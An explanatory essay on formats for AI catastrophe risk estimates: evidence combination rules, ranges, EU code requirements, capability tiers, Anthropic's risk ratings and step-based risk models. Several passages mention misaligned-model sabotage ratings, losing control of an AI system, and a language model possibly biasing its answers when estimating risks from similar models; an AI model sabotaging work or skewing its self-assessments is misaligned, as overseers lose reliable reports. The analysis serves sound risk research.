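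| | B: catastrophe (0.06) | B: none (0.24) | B: ignorance (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.045) | 0.0027, catastrophe | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, catastrophe |
| A: none (0.255) | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, none | 0.1785, none |
| A: ignorance (0.7) | 0.0420, catastrophe | 0.1680, none | 0.4900, ignorance |

The totals are 0.0762 for catastrophe, 0.4077 for no catastrophe, 0.49 for ignorance and 0.0261 for conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides the other totals by 1 − 0.0261 so that they add up to 1. The result is [0.078, 0.419, 0.503], which gives catastrophe a Belief of 7.8% and a Plausibility of 58%.

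The combined Belief is higher than either expert's, and the ignorance has fallen from 70% to 50%. But the rule is meant for independent, reliable evidence, as Pichon notes in *Reliability and Dependence in the Combination of Evidence* (2024), and AI experts share much of their evidence. If ten of them each had the triplet [0.05, 0.25, 0.7], the rule would reduce their ignorance to 4.5%, even if all ten had read the same three articles. For experts with shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is related to the averages used for ordinary probabilities. It leaves ignorance at 70% in the two-expert example.

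Dempster's rule can also mislead when the base rate is low. If the analyst fully trusts the experts' estimates of 15% and 20%, the triplets contain no ignorance and the rule gives a combined probability of 4.2%. Lohn explains that both experts are providing evidence against catastrophe, so combining their estimates should lower the probability. That is right if both experts started from 50%. If they started from a base rate of 1%, both have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and the correct combined probability is 81% if their evidence is separate.

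### Zadeh's objection

Sentz and Ferson retell a case, found by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, in which Dempster's rule seems absurd. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, and the rule multiplies their chances for it to get 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. It then discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides by what is left, which makes the tumour 100% certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which advocates a rival rule, shows that the answer is still 100% however small a chance the doctors give the tumour, as long as it isn't zero.

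Defenders blame the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it 0%, and the second ruled out meningitis the same way. If both are right, only the tumour is left. *Zadeh Example* cites a 2005 paper by Rolf Haenni that makes this kind of defence. It then models the case so that either doctor could be right, and the tumour's Plausibility falls to about 2%.

Slightly doubting the doctors has a similar effect. If the analyst treats each as 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the tumour only 1%, and meningitis and concussion 47% each. So the rule doesn't have to produce absurd results, but an analyst who treats confident experts as fully reliable can get one without noticing. This is a real danger with AI risk because some experts are nearly certain of catastrophe and others nearly certain there won't be one.

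Yager's rule avoids the problem by treating conflict as ignorance. For the doctors, it gives 0.01% to the tumour and 99.99% to ignorance, which is safer but not much help to the patient. The choice of rule also matters in less extreme cases. For the two experts who said 15% and 20% and assigned nothing to ignorance, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 4.2% with Dempster's rule and 32% with Yager's. Lohn calls these varied and sometimes strange results an important shortcoming.

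### Ranges, distributions and confidence ratings

Experts can show ignorance without new mathematics, most simply by giving a range such as "1% to 9%". But a range can confuse the people who have to act on it. In spring 2011, US officials' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that an analyst can always condense a range into a single, clearer number. They are right when there is one immediate decision to make. If the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, a bet on the event is worth the same as if the chance were 5%.

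The range still matters if there is time to learn more, as long as the expert explains what it means. "1% to 9%" could mean the spread of opinion among her colleagues, or where she expects her own estimate to be after another month of work. Some experts resist giving even a range because, according to *Communicating Uncertainty*, they feel that being explicit about their uncertainty also suggests more precision than they have.

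A full distribution shows how likely each value in the range is. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used one to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The best estimate was about 1.6%, but Bates warned that averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and preferred to show the whole distribution. A distribution is more informative than one number, but it is harder to justify because it requires more assumptions. Lohn objects that analysts rarely have good reason to choose a particular shape, such as a bell curve.

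A third option is to state a probability and rate one's confidence in it separately. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, warn that "confidence" can mean how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, or how much new information would change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI extinction forecasts rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable people could disagree widely about them.

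Two people can give the same probability but revise it by very different amounts when they get new information. Suppose both put the chance that an AI company has a serious accident in a given year at 3%. One has a year of records for each of 100 companies, three of which had a serious accident. The other has a hunch, which she gives as much weight as records of ten companies. If the next company they look at has a serious accident, the first person's estimate rises to 4% and the second's to 12%. A government that hears "3%, low confidence" can't tell whether to expect a jump that large. It would learn more from "3%, but one serious accident would raise it to 12%".

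### Can a rating express ignorance?

A rating from 1 to 5 can hide ignorance at least as well as a percentage can, although people who distrust precise probabilities often prefer the rating because it looks suitably rough. Someone who ticks 3 or answers 50% may think the risk is moderate or may have no idea.

A rating is imprecise, but its bands are the same for all experts, however uncertain they are. An expert who thinks the chance is between 2% and 3% would have to tick "under 10%", and so would one who thinks it is between 0.001% and 9%.

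An ordinal scale can express ignorance if people may tick several neighbouring categories, or none. Dempster-Shafer theory does something similar when it gives weight to a set of outcomes. MIT's Delphi study, for example, could have added a box for points that experts didn't know where to put. An expert might then put 5 points on "catastrophic", 55 on the lower levels and 40 in the box. Her Belief in catastrophe would be 5% and her Plausibility 45%. In the actual survey, she would have had to divide those 40 points among the five levels, and an even split would have raised her chance of catastrophe from 5% to 13%.

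### Does every decision imply a probability?

Defenders of numbers often reply that governments can't avoid probabilities, because doing nothing is also a decision. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion AI catastrophe by a tenth. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that refuses to fund it therefore seems to act as if the chance were lower.

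But it may refuse for other reasons, such as doubting that the programme would work or believing it has no right to impose the programme's rules. Even if cost is its only concern, its refusal implies only that it puts the chance below 0.1%. So a decision needs much less than a precise number. In the tournament, at least three-quarters of the AI experts gave estimates above 0.1% for extinction alone. On these figures, they would all support the programme, although some of their estimates were dozens of times higher than others.

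Precision matters when the range of estimates includes the threshold for acting. An official who thinks the chance is between 0.01% and 5% has to decide how much weight to give each end, which is close to choosing a probability. Belief and Plausibility don't help much here, because almost any threshold falls between a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn suggests that high Plausibility could motivate stronger action on AI. But any disaster that nobody has studied has a high Plausibility, so a government that acted on Plausibility alone would also have to prepare for unstudied disasters such as an alien invasion.

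Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are attractive where they exist. But a government that accepted only such policies would reject the $1 billion programme whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.5% or 20%, because the programme isn't worth its cost if the risk is negligible. It would make the same choices as a government that put the probability near zero, even though it never stated a probability.

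*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes a different way to decide, in which people suggest several actions, criticize them, and choose the one that best survives the criticism. This could work well for finding flaws in a plan. But one obvious criticism of the safety programme is that a catastrophe is too unlikely to justify spending $1 billion, and nobody can answer that criticism without some idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

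A single probability of catastrophe isn't enough for a decision either. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If people are certain to deflect it, the chance of extinction is about zero, but they still have to deflect it. Officials need to know the chance of catastrophe with and without a policy, and surveys that ask only for the overall chance of AI catastrophe provide neither.

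### Arguing about a number

Another defence of numbers is that they expose disagreement. Alexander points out that a 5% chance and a 25% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 could both count as "unlikely", although a space agency might plan very differently for each. Even the IPCC's official definition of "unlikely" covers both. Similarly, one reader may take Narayanan and Kapoor's "negligible" to mean 1% while another takes it to mean one in a million, and they would disagree about the $1 billion programme without knowing why.

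But a number can hide disagreement too. Lohn's two experts both say 25% but disagree about almost everything else. Comparing percentages shows only whether people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so it is worth asking how they see the evidence as well.

Numbers are also easier to challenge. If an expert says 10%, a colleague can ask why it isn't 1%, or whether it is consistent with the expert's estimate for a later date. Correcting the number is much harder, as the tournament's long and mostly fruitless arguments showed.

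Experts could make correction easier by stating in advance what would change their estimates. One might say that her estimate of 3% would rise to 10% if a company lost control of an AI system for a week before 2030, and fall to 2% if no company did. To be consistent, she must put the chance of such an incident at one in eight (10% × 1/8 + 2% × 7/8 = 3%), a forecast that other people can check by 2030.

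## How does the format affect decisions about AI?

To follow a rule such as "don't release a model if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%", a company needs a numeric estimate of that chance. To use a system of tiers, it only needs to know which tier the risk falls into. When it tells the public about the risk, it will probably use words.

Suppose a company's safety team believes that a new model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Whether this belief stops the release depends on the form of the rule:

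| Form | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Delay the release if the chance is above 1% | Delay |
| Tier | Delay the release if the risk is at least "medium", which starts at 5% | Release |
| Public statement | The company writes "highly unlikely", and a minister steps in if she thinks the chance is above 2% | Depends on the minister |

In Kucharski's quiz, the middle 80% of answers for "highly unlikely" ran from 1% to 20%, so two ministers given that phrase might disagree about whether to intervene. The period over which a rule measures risk also matters. A 3% chance over five years is about 0.6% a year, so a threshold of 1% a year would allow the release.

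### What the EU asks companies to estimate

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Companies can follow it to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, or show compliance another way. The Commission can enforce these rules from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

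The part on the most serious risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can choose the format. The chapter gives three examples:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a risk matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high"
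- a risk matrix in numbers, with a percentage range and a range of damage in euros

The team that thinks the chance is 3% could therefore report it to the EU's AI Office as "moderate", "unlikely" or a range such as "1–5%". The example gives no range for "unlikely", which means 0–33% in the IPCC's table and 20–45% in the US intelligence table.

The chapter has stricter rules for tiers. For the main risks, companies must define "measurable" tiers in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional.

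A team may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin, for example in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. A margin is easy to apply if the team has estimated a risk as a number, such as 3%, because it can double the number and check whether 6% would still be acceptable. If the team has only rated the risk "moderate", it can raise the rating to "high", but nobody knows how large a margin that is.

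### Tiers based on capabilities

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which typically set out what a company will do once a model reaches a certain capability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and object that such thresholds measure capabilities, not risks. The risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model, whom they would attack and how well the victims can defend themselves. A model that anyone can download and an equally capable one behind strict monitoring would fall in the same capability tier, although the first is probably more dangerous.

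Some of the boundaries are also vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the chance has doubled but risen by only one percentage point, so a company could honestly call the uplift meaningful or not.

A numeric threshold can still require a lot of judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is compressing two years of progress into one, according to online notes titled *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. To apply it, someone has to decide how much progress counts as a year's worth.

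California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses numbers for severity and words for likelihood. As Jackson and colleagues summarize it, the law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anyone can count deaths after an accident, but "plausibly" could mean 10% to one company and 0.1% to another. The law's threshold for "catastrophic" is also much lower than in MIT's Delphi study, where an accident that kills 60 people is only "substantial", two levels below the top.

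### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its first Risk Report, an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its AI systems, in February 2026. The report came under a new version of the company's safety framework, which puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of the same online notes. Anthropic summarizes these assessments in words, and its wording for the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) changed over the year.

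In a separate report that February, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) described this as "low, but not negligible". Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" to a word for low likelihood roughly halves the probability people attach to it. If the same is true of "low", readers of the news story may have imagined about twice the risk that readers of the report did.

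In April Anthropic kept its overall risk rating at "very low" for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said the risk was "higher than for previous models".

In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

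These phrases contain no numbers, so they don't show which increase was larger. If "very low" ended at 1%, the risk could have risen from 0.1% to 0.9% in April and from 0.9% to 1.1% in August. Only the smaller increase would then have changed the rating and made the news. A wording error can also look the same as a real change. The summary of a document on two newer models called the alignment risk "low" when the main text called it "very low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in June.

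A rating can stay the same while the evidence for it gets weaker, so a reader who sees only the rating can miss the change. A blog commentary on the August document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the risk from automated AI research remained "low" but that the company seemed less sure of this. Its best tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models.

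The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor exchanges without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog commentary says the company then revised its earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. If the company had calculated the rating using a stated share of filtered conversations, outsiders could have corrected that share and seen how much the result changed.

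GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports for making the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's current framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section on external review. Reviewers can check tests and arguments, but they can't judge whether "low" is the right word unless they know what Anthropic means by it.

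### Is a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable?

In the MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", and that this would probably trigger mandatory safety measures. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, makes the comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The only frameworks the study cites for its claim are two sets of US dam safety guidelines.

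The comparison assumes that the experts' 10% is the kind of probability those guidelines were written for, but it is an average of personal estimates, and partition dependence may have raised it. Even the corrected figure of 5.7% from the earlier example (with a λ of 0.3) would mean 57,000 expected deaths from a disaster that kills a million people. A government that found 10% intolerable would be very unlikely to accept 5.7%.

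A larger format effect could change the conclusion. If experts' answers fell as far as the public's did in the 1-in-X experiment, 10% would become 1 in 6 million. Nobody knows whether they would. Saeri and colleagues defend their figures as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That makes an error of a factor of 600,000 less likely, but the true figure could still be 1%.

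The claim also depends on the type of catastrophe. A standard for dam collapses is not much help in deciding whether to tolerate heavy fraud losses, which can also count as catastrophic on MIT's scale.

Safety standards also apply to a single unit, such as one dam or one aircraft. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For one plane flying continuously, that is one failure in about 114,000 years. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, or roughly 2,400 times as high. But if 10,000 planes were always in the air and each failed at the permitted rate, the chance of at least one such failure within five years would be 35%. The MIT figures are for the whole world, so comparing them with the limit for one plane is misleading.

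The claim is strongest for a single disaster that kills a million people, because even a 1% chance of that would be alarming. It is much weaker when applied to all 18 risks above the 10% line, since some may be there because of financial losses or the response format.

### Breaking a risk into steps

Engineers in older industries often estimate the chance of a disaster by breaking it into smaller events. A US study of nuclear reactors did this on a large scale in 1975, according to Jackson and colleagues. Murray and colleagues adapt the approach to AI in six steps:

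1. Choose scenarios that represent a wider risk, such as a criminal group that attacks hospitals with ransomware.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps an attack must complete and the damage if it succeeds.
3. Estimate each of these without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose evidence of what AI can do, mainly benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
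5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into an overall estimate, such as the probability of more than a certain amount of damage in a year.

The experts follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). They make their own estimates, discuss them as a group, and revise them in private, and the researchers then combine the revised answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the true value lies between them.

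A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from a distribution fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to get a range of outcomes. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so a pessimist's estimates are not mixed with an optimist's.

A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model to simulate five experts, each with a detailed description. One was a "red team operator" who tests companies' defences by attacking them. Averaging the five simulated experts' answers gives less protection against error than averaging five people's answers, because the same model produces them all and probably makes many of the same mistakes.

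Tests of the method so far are encouraging but small. The researchers gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. The simulated experts gave similar results when the researchers switched between two related benchmarks, and their estimates closely matched those of one of the two groups of human experts.

### How a small bias grows

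Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, each attack must complete five steps to succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. Experts give every step a 40% chance of success without AI and a 50% chance with it. The lower half of the table shows the results if all their estimates are double the true probabilities.

| | Chance of each step | Chance of all five | Damage per year |
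|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers, without AI | 40% | 1.0% | $20 million |
| Experts' answers, with AI | 50% | 3.1% | $63 million |
| Corrected, without AI | 20% | 0.03% | $0.6 million |
| Corrected, with AI | 25% | 0.1% | $2 million |

If each of five steps has an error of a factor of 2, the errors can multiply to a factor of 32. If a regulator's limit were $10 million a year, the experts' answers would put the model above it, but the corrected ones would put it well below.

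The errors compound this much only if they are all in the same direction. If each step were typically wrong by a factor of 2 in a random direction, the total would typically be wrong by a factor of about 5. Biases from the response format are more dangerous than random errors because every step uses the same format, which can bias them all in the same direction.

A yes-or-no question can pull answers towards 50%, so people overestimate the unlikely steps in a scenario and underestimate the likely ones. If answers move 30% of the way to 50% (a λ of 0.3), a true 20% becomes 29%, and multiplying five such steps gives 6.4 times the true probability. A true 80% becomes 71%, and five such steps give a result that is 45% too low. In a scenario with both kinds of step, the errors would partly cancel.

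The advantages of breaking a risk into steps may outweigh this problem. An expert estimates five steps at about 40% each instead of judging one tiny probability. She has more experience with probabilities in that range, and past attacks may provide data on some of the steps.

Comparisons are also more reliable than totals. In the table, AI triples the damage even if the answers are all twice as high as they should be, because the error affects both estimates equally. A pull towards 50% would not cancel out as fully. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models. Two models may give different totals for the yearly damage but the same answer about which of three safety measures would help most, and this shared answer is useful even if neither total is right.

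### What nobody has validated

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop with 22 experts about the problems of such models. Murray co-wrote both papers, so the second is partly a list of weaknesses by people who want the method to succeed. The most serious weakness is that nobody has checked the models against outcomes, because the AI catastrophes they describe have not happened. Even records of cyberattacks often don't show whether the attackers used AI.

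The simulated experts' answers can be consistent and plausible, but nobody has shown that they are accurate either. The method may also be circular, because a language model is estimating how dangerous similar models are. A more capable model might recognise what the questions are for and bias its answers.

Most models also treat their quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If the five steps in the example always succeeded or failed together, an attack would have a 40% chance of success instead of 1%. Murray and colleagues account for dependence between steps by asking experts to judge each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. But they don't model every connection, such as the possibility that a higher chance of success may attract more attackers.

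The estimates are often lower bounds, because no set of scenarios covers everything that could go wrong. If a few scenarios already add up to more risk than the limit allows, a regulator has a reason to act, provided the estimates are sound. If they add up to less, the scenarios the researchers left out could still push the total over the limit.

Researchers can check some steps in the chain. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with an AI system's help and others without it. The results can show whether experts were right about a particular step, even if the whole chain remains untested.

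### The case for tiers and words

Tiers are easier to enforce than probabilities. If a tier begins when a model can solve a certain set of tasks nine times out of ten, a regulator can run the same tasks to check whether the company put its model in the right tier. The regulator has no such test for a company's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 3%.

A numeric limit would also tempt companies to adjust their estimates. Suppose the limit is 1% and a company's five-step calculation gives 1.5%. The company could lower its estimate for each step by a tenth, which would be hard to dispute, and get 0.9%. Companies can also try to influence test results, but a regulator can at least repeat the tests.

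Rules based on benchmarks are also faster to apply. Developers release new models often and can run benchmarks on each one quickly, while experts may need a month to assess one scenario. A rule that required a full risk model before every release would be slow or would depend on old estimates.

Someone still has to judge the risk to decide where a tier should begin. If they think a capability creates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the true chance is 5%, the rule will be easy to enforce but far too weak. Tiers also stop working when models get nearly perfect scores on the tests behind them, as Anthropic found with automated research. The company then has to rely on judgment again.

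Jackson and colleagues describe a compromise by Wisakanto and colleagues, who put risks into bands instead of giving them exact probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, the bands cover whole orders of magnitude. A regulator could attach a fixed response to each band. The bands still rest on estimates that nobody can fully check, but a small change to an estimate would move a risk into a different band only if the estimate were near a border.

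Likelihood words are quick to write and don't imply false precision, but they are harder to enforce than tiers. A regulator can punish a company for skipping a required test, but would struggle to prove that a risk was "low" instead of "very low". Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of ten times as much damage is easier to refute, and therefore easier to learn from, than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

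The EU's code partly addresses this. A company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. For example, it could write that a risk is "very low" as long as its filters cover every conversation. If it later found that the filters had been off, it would be clear that the rating no longer held, even without a number.
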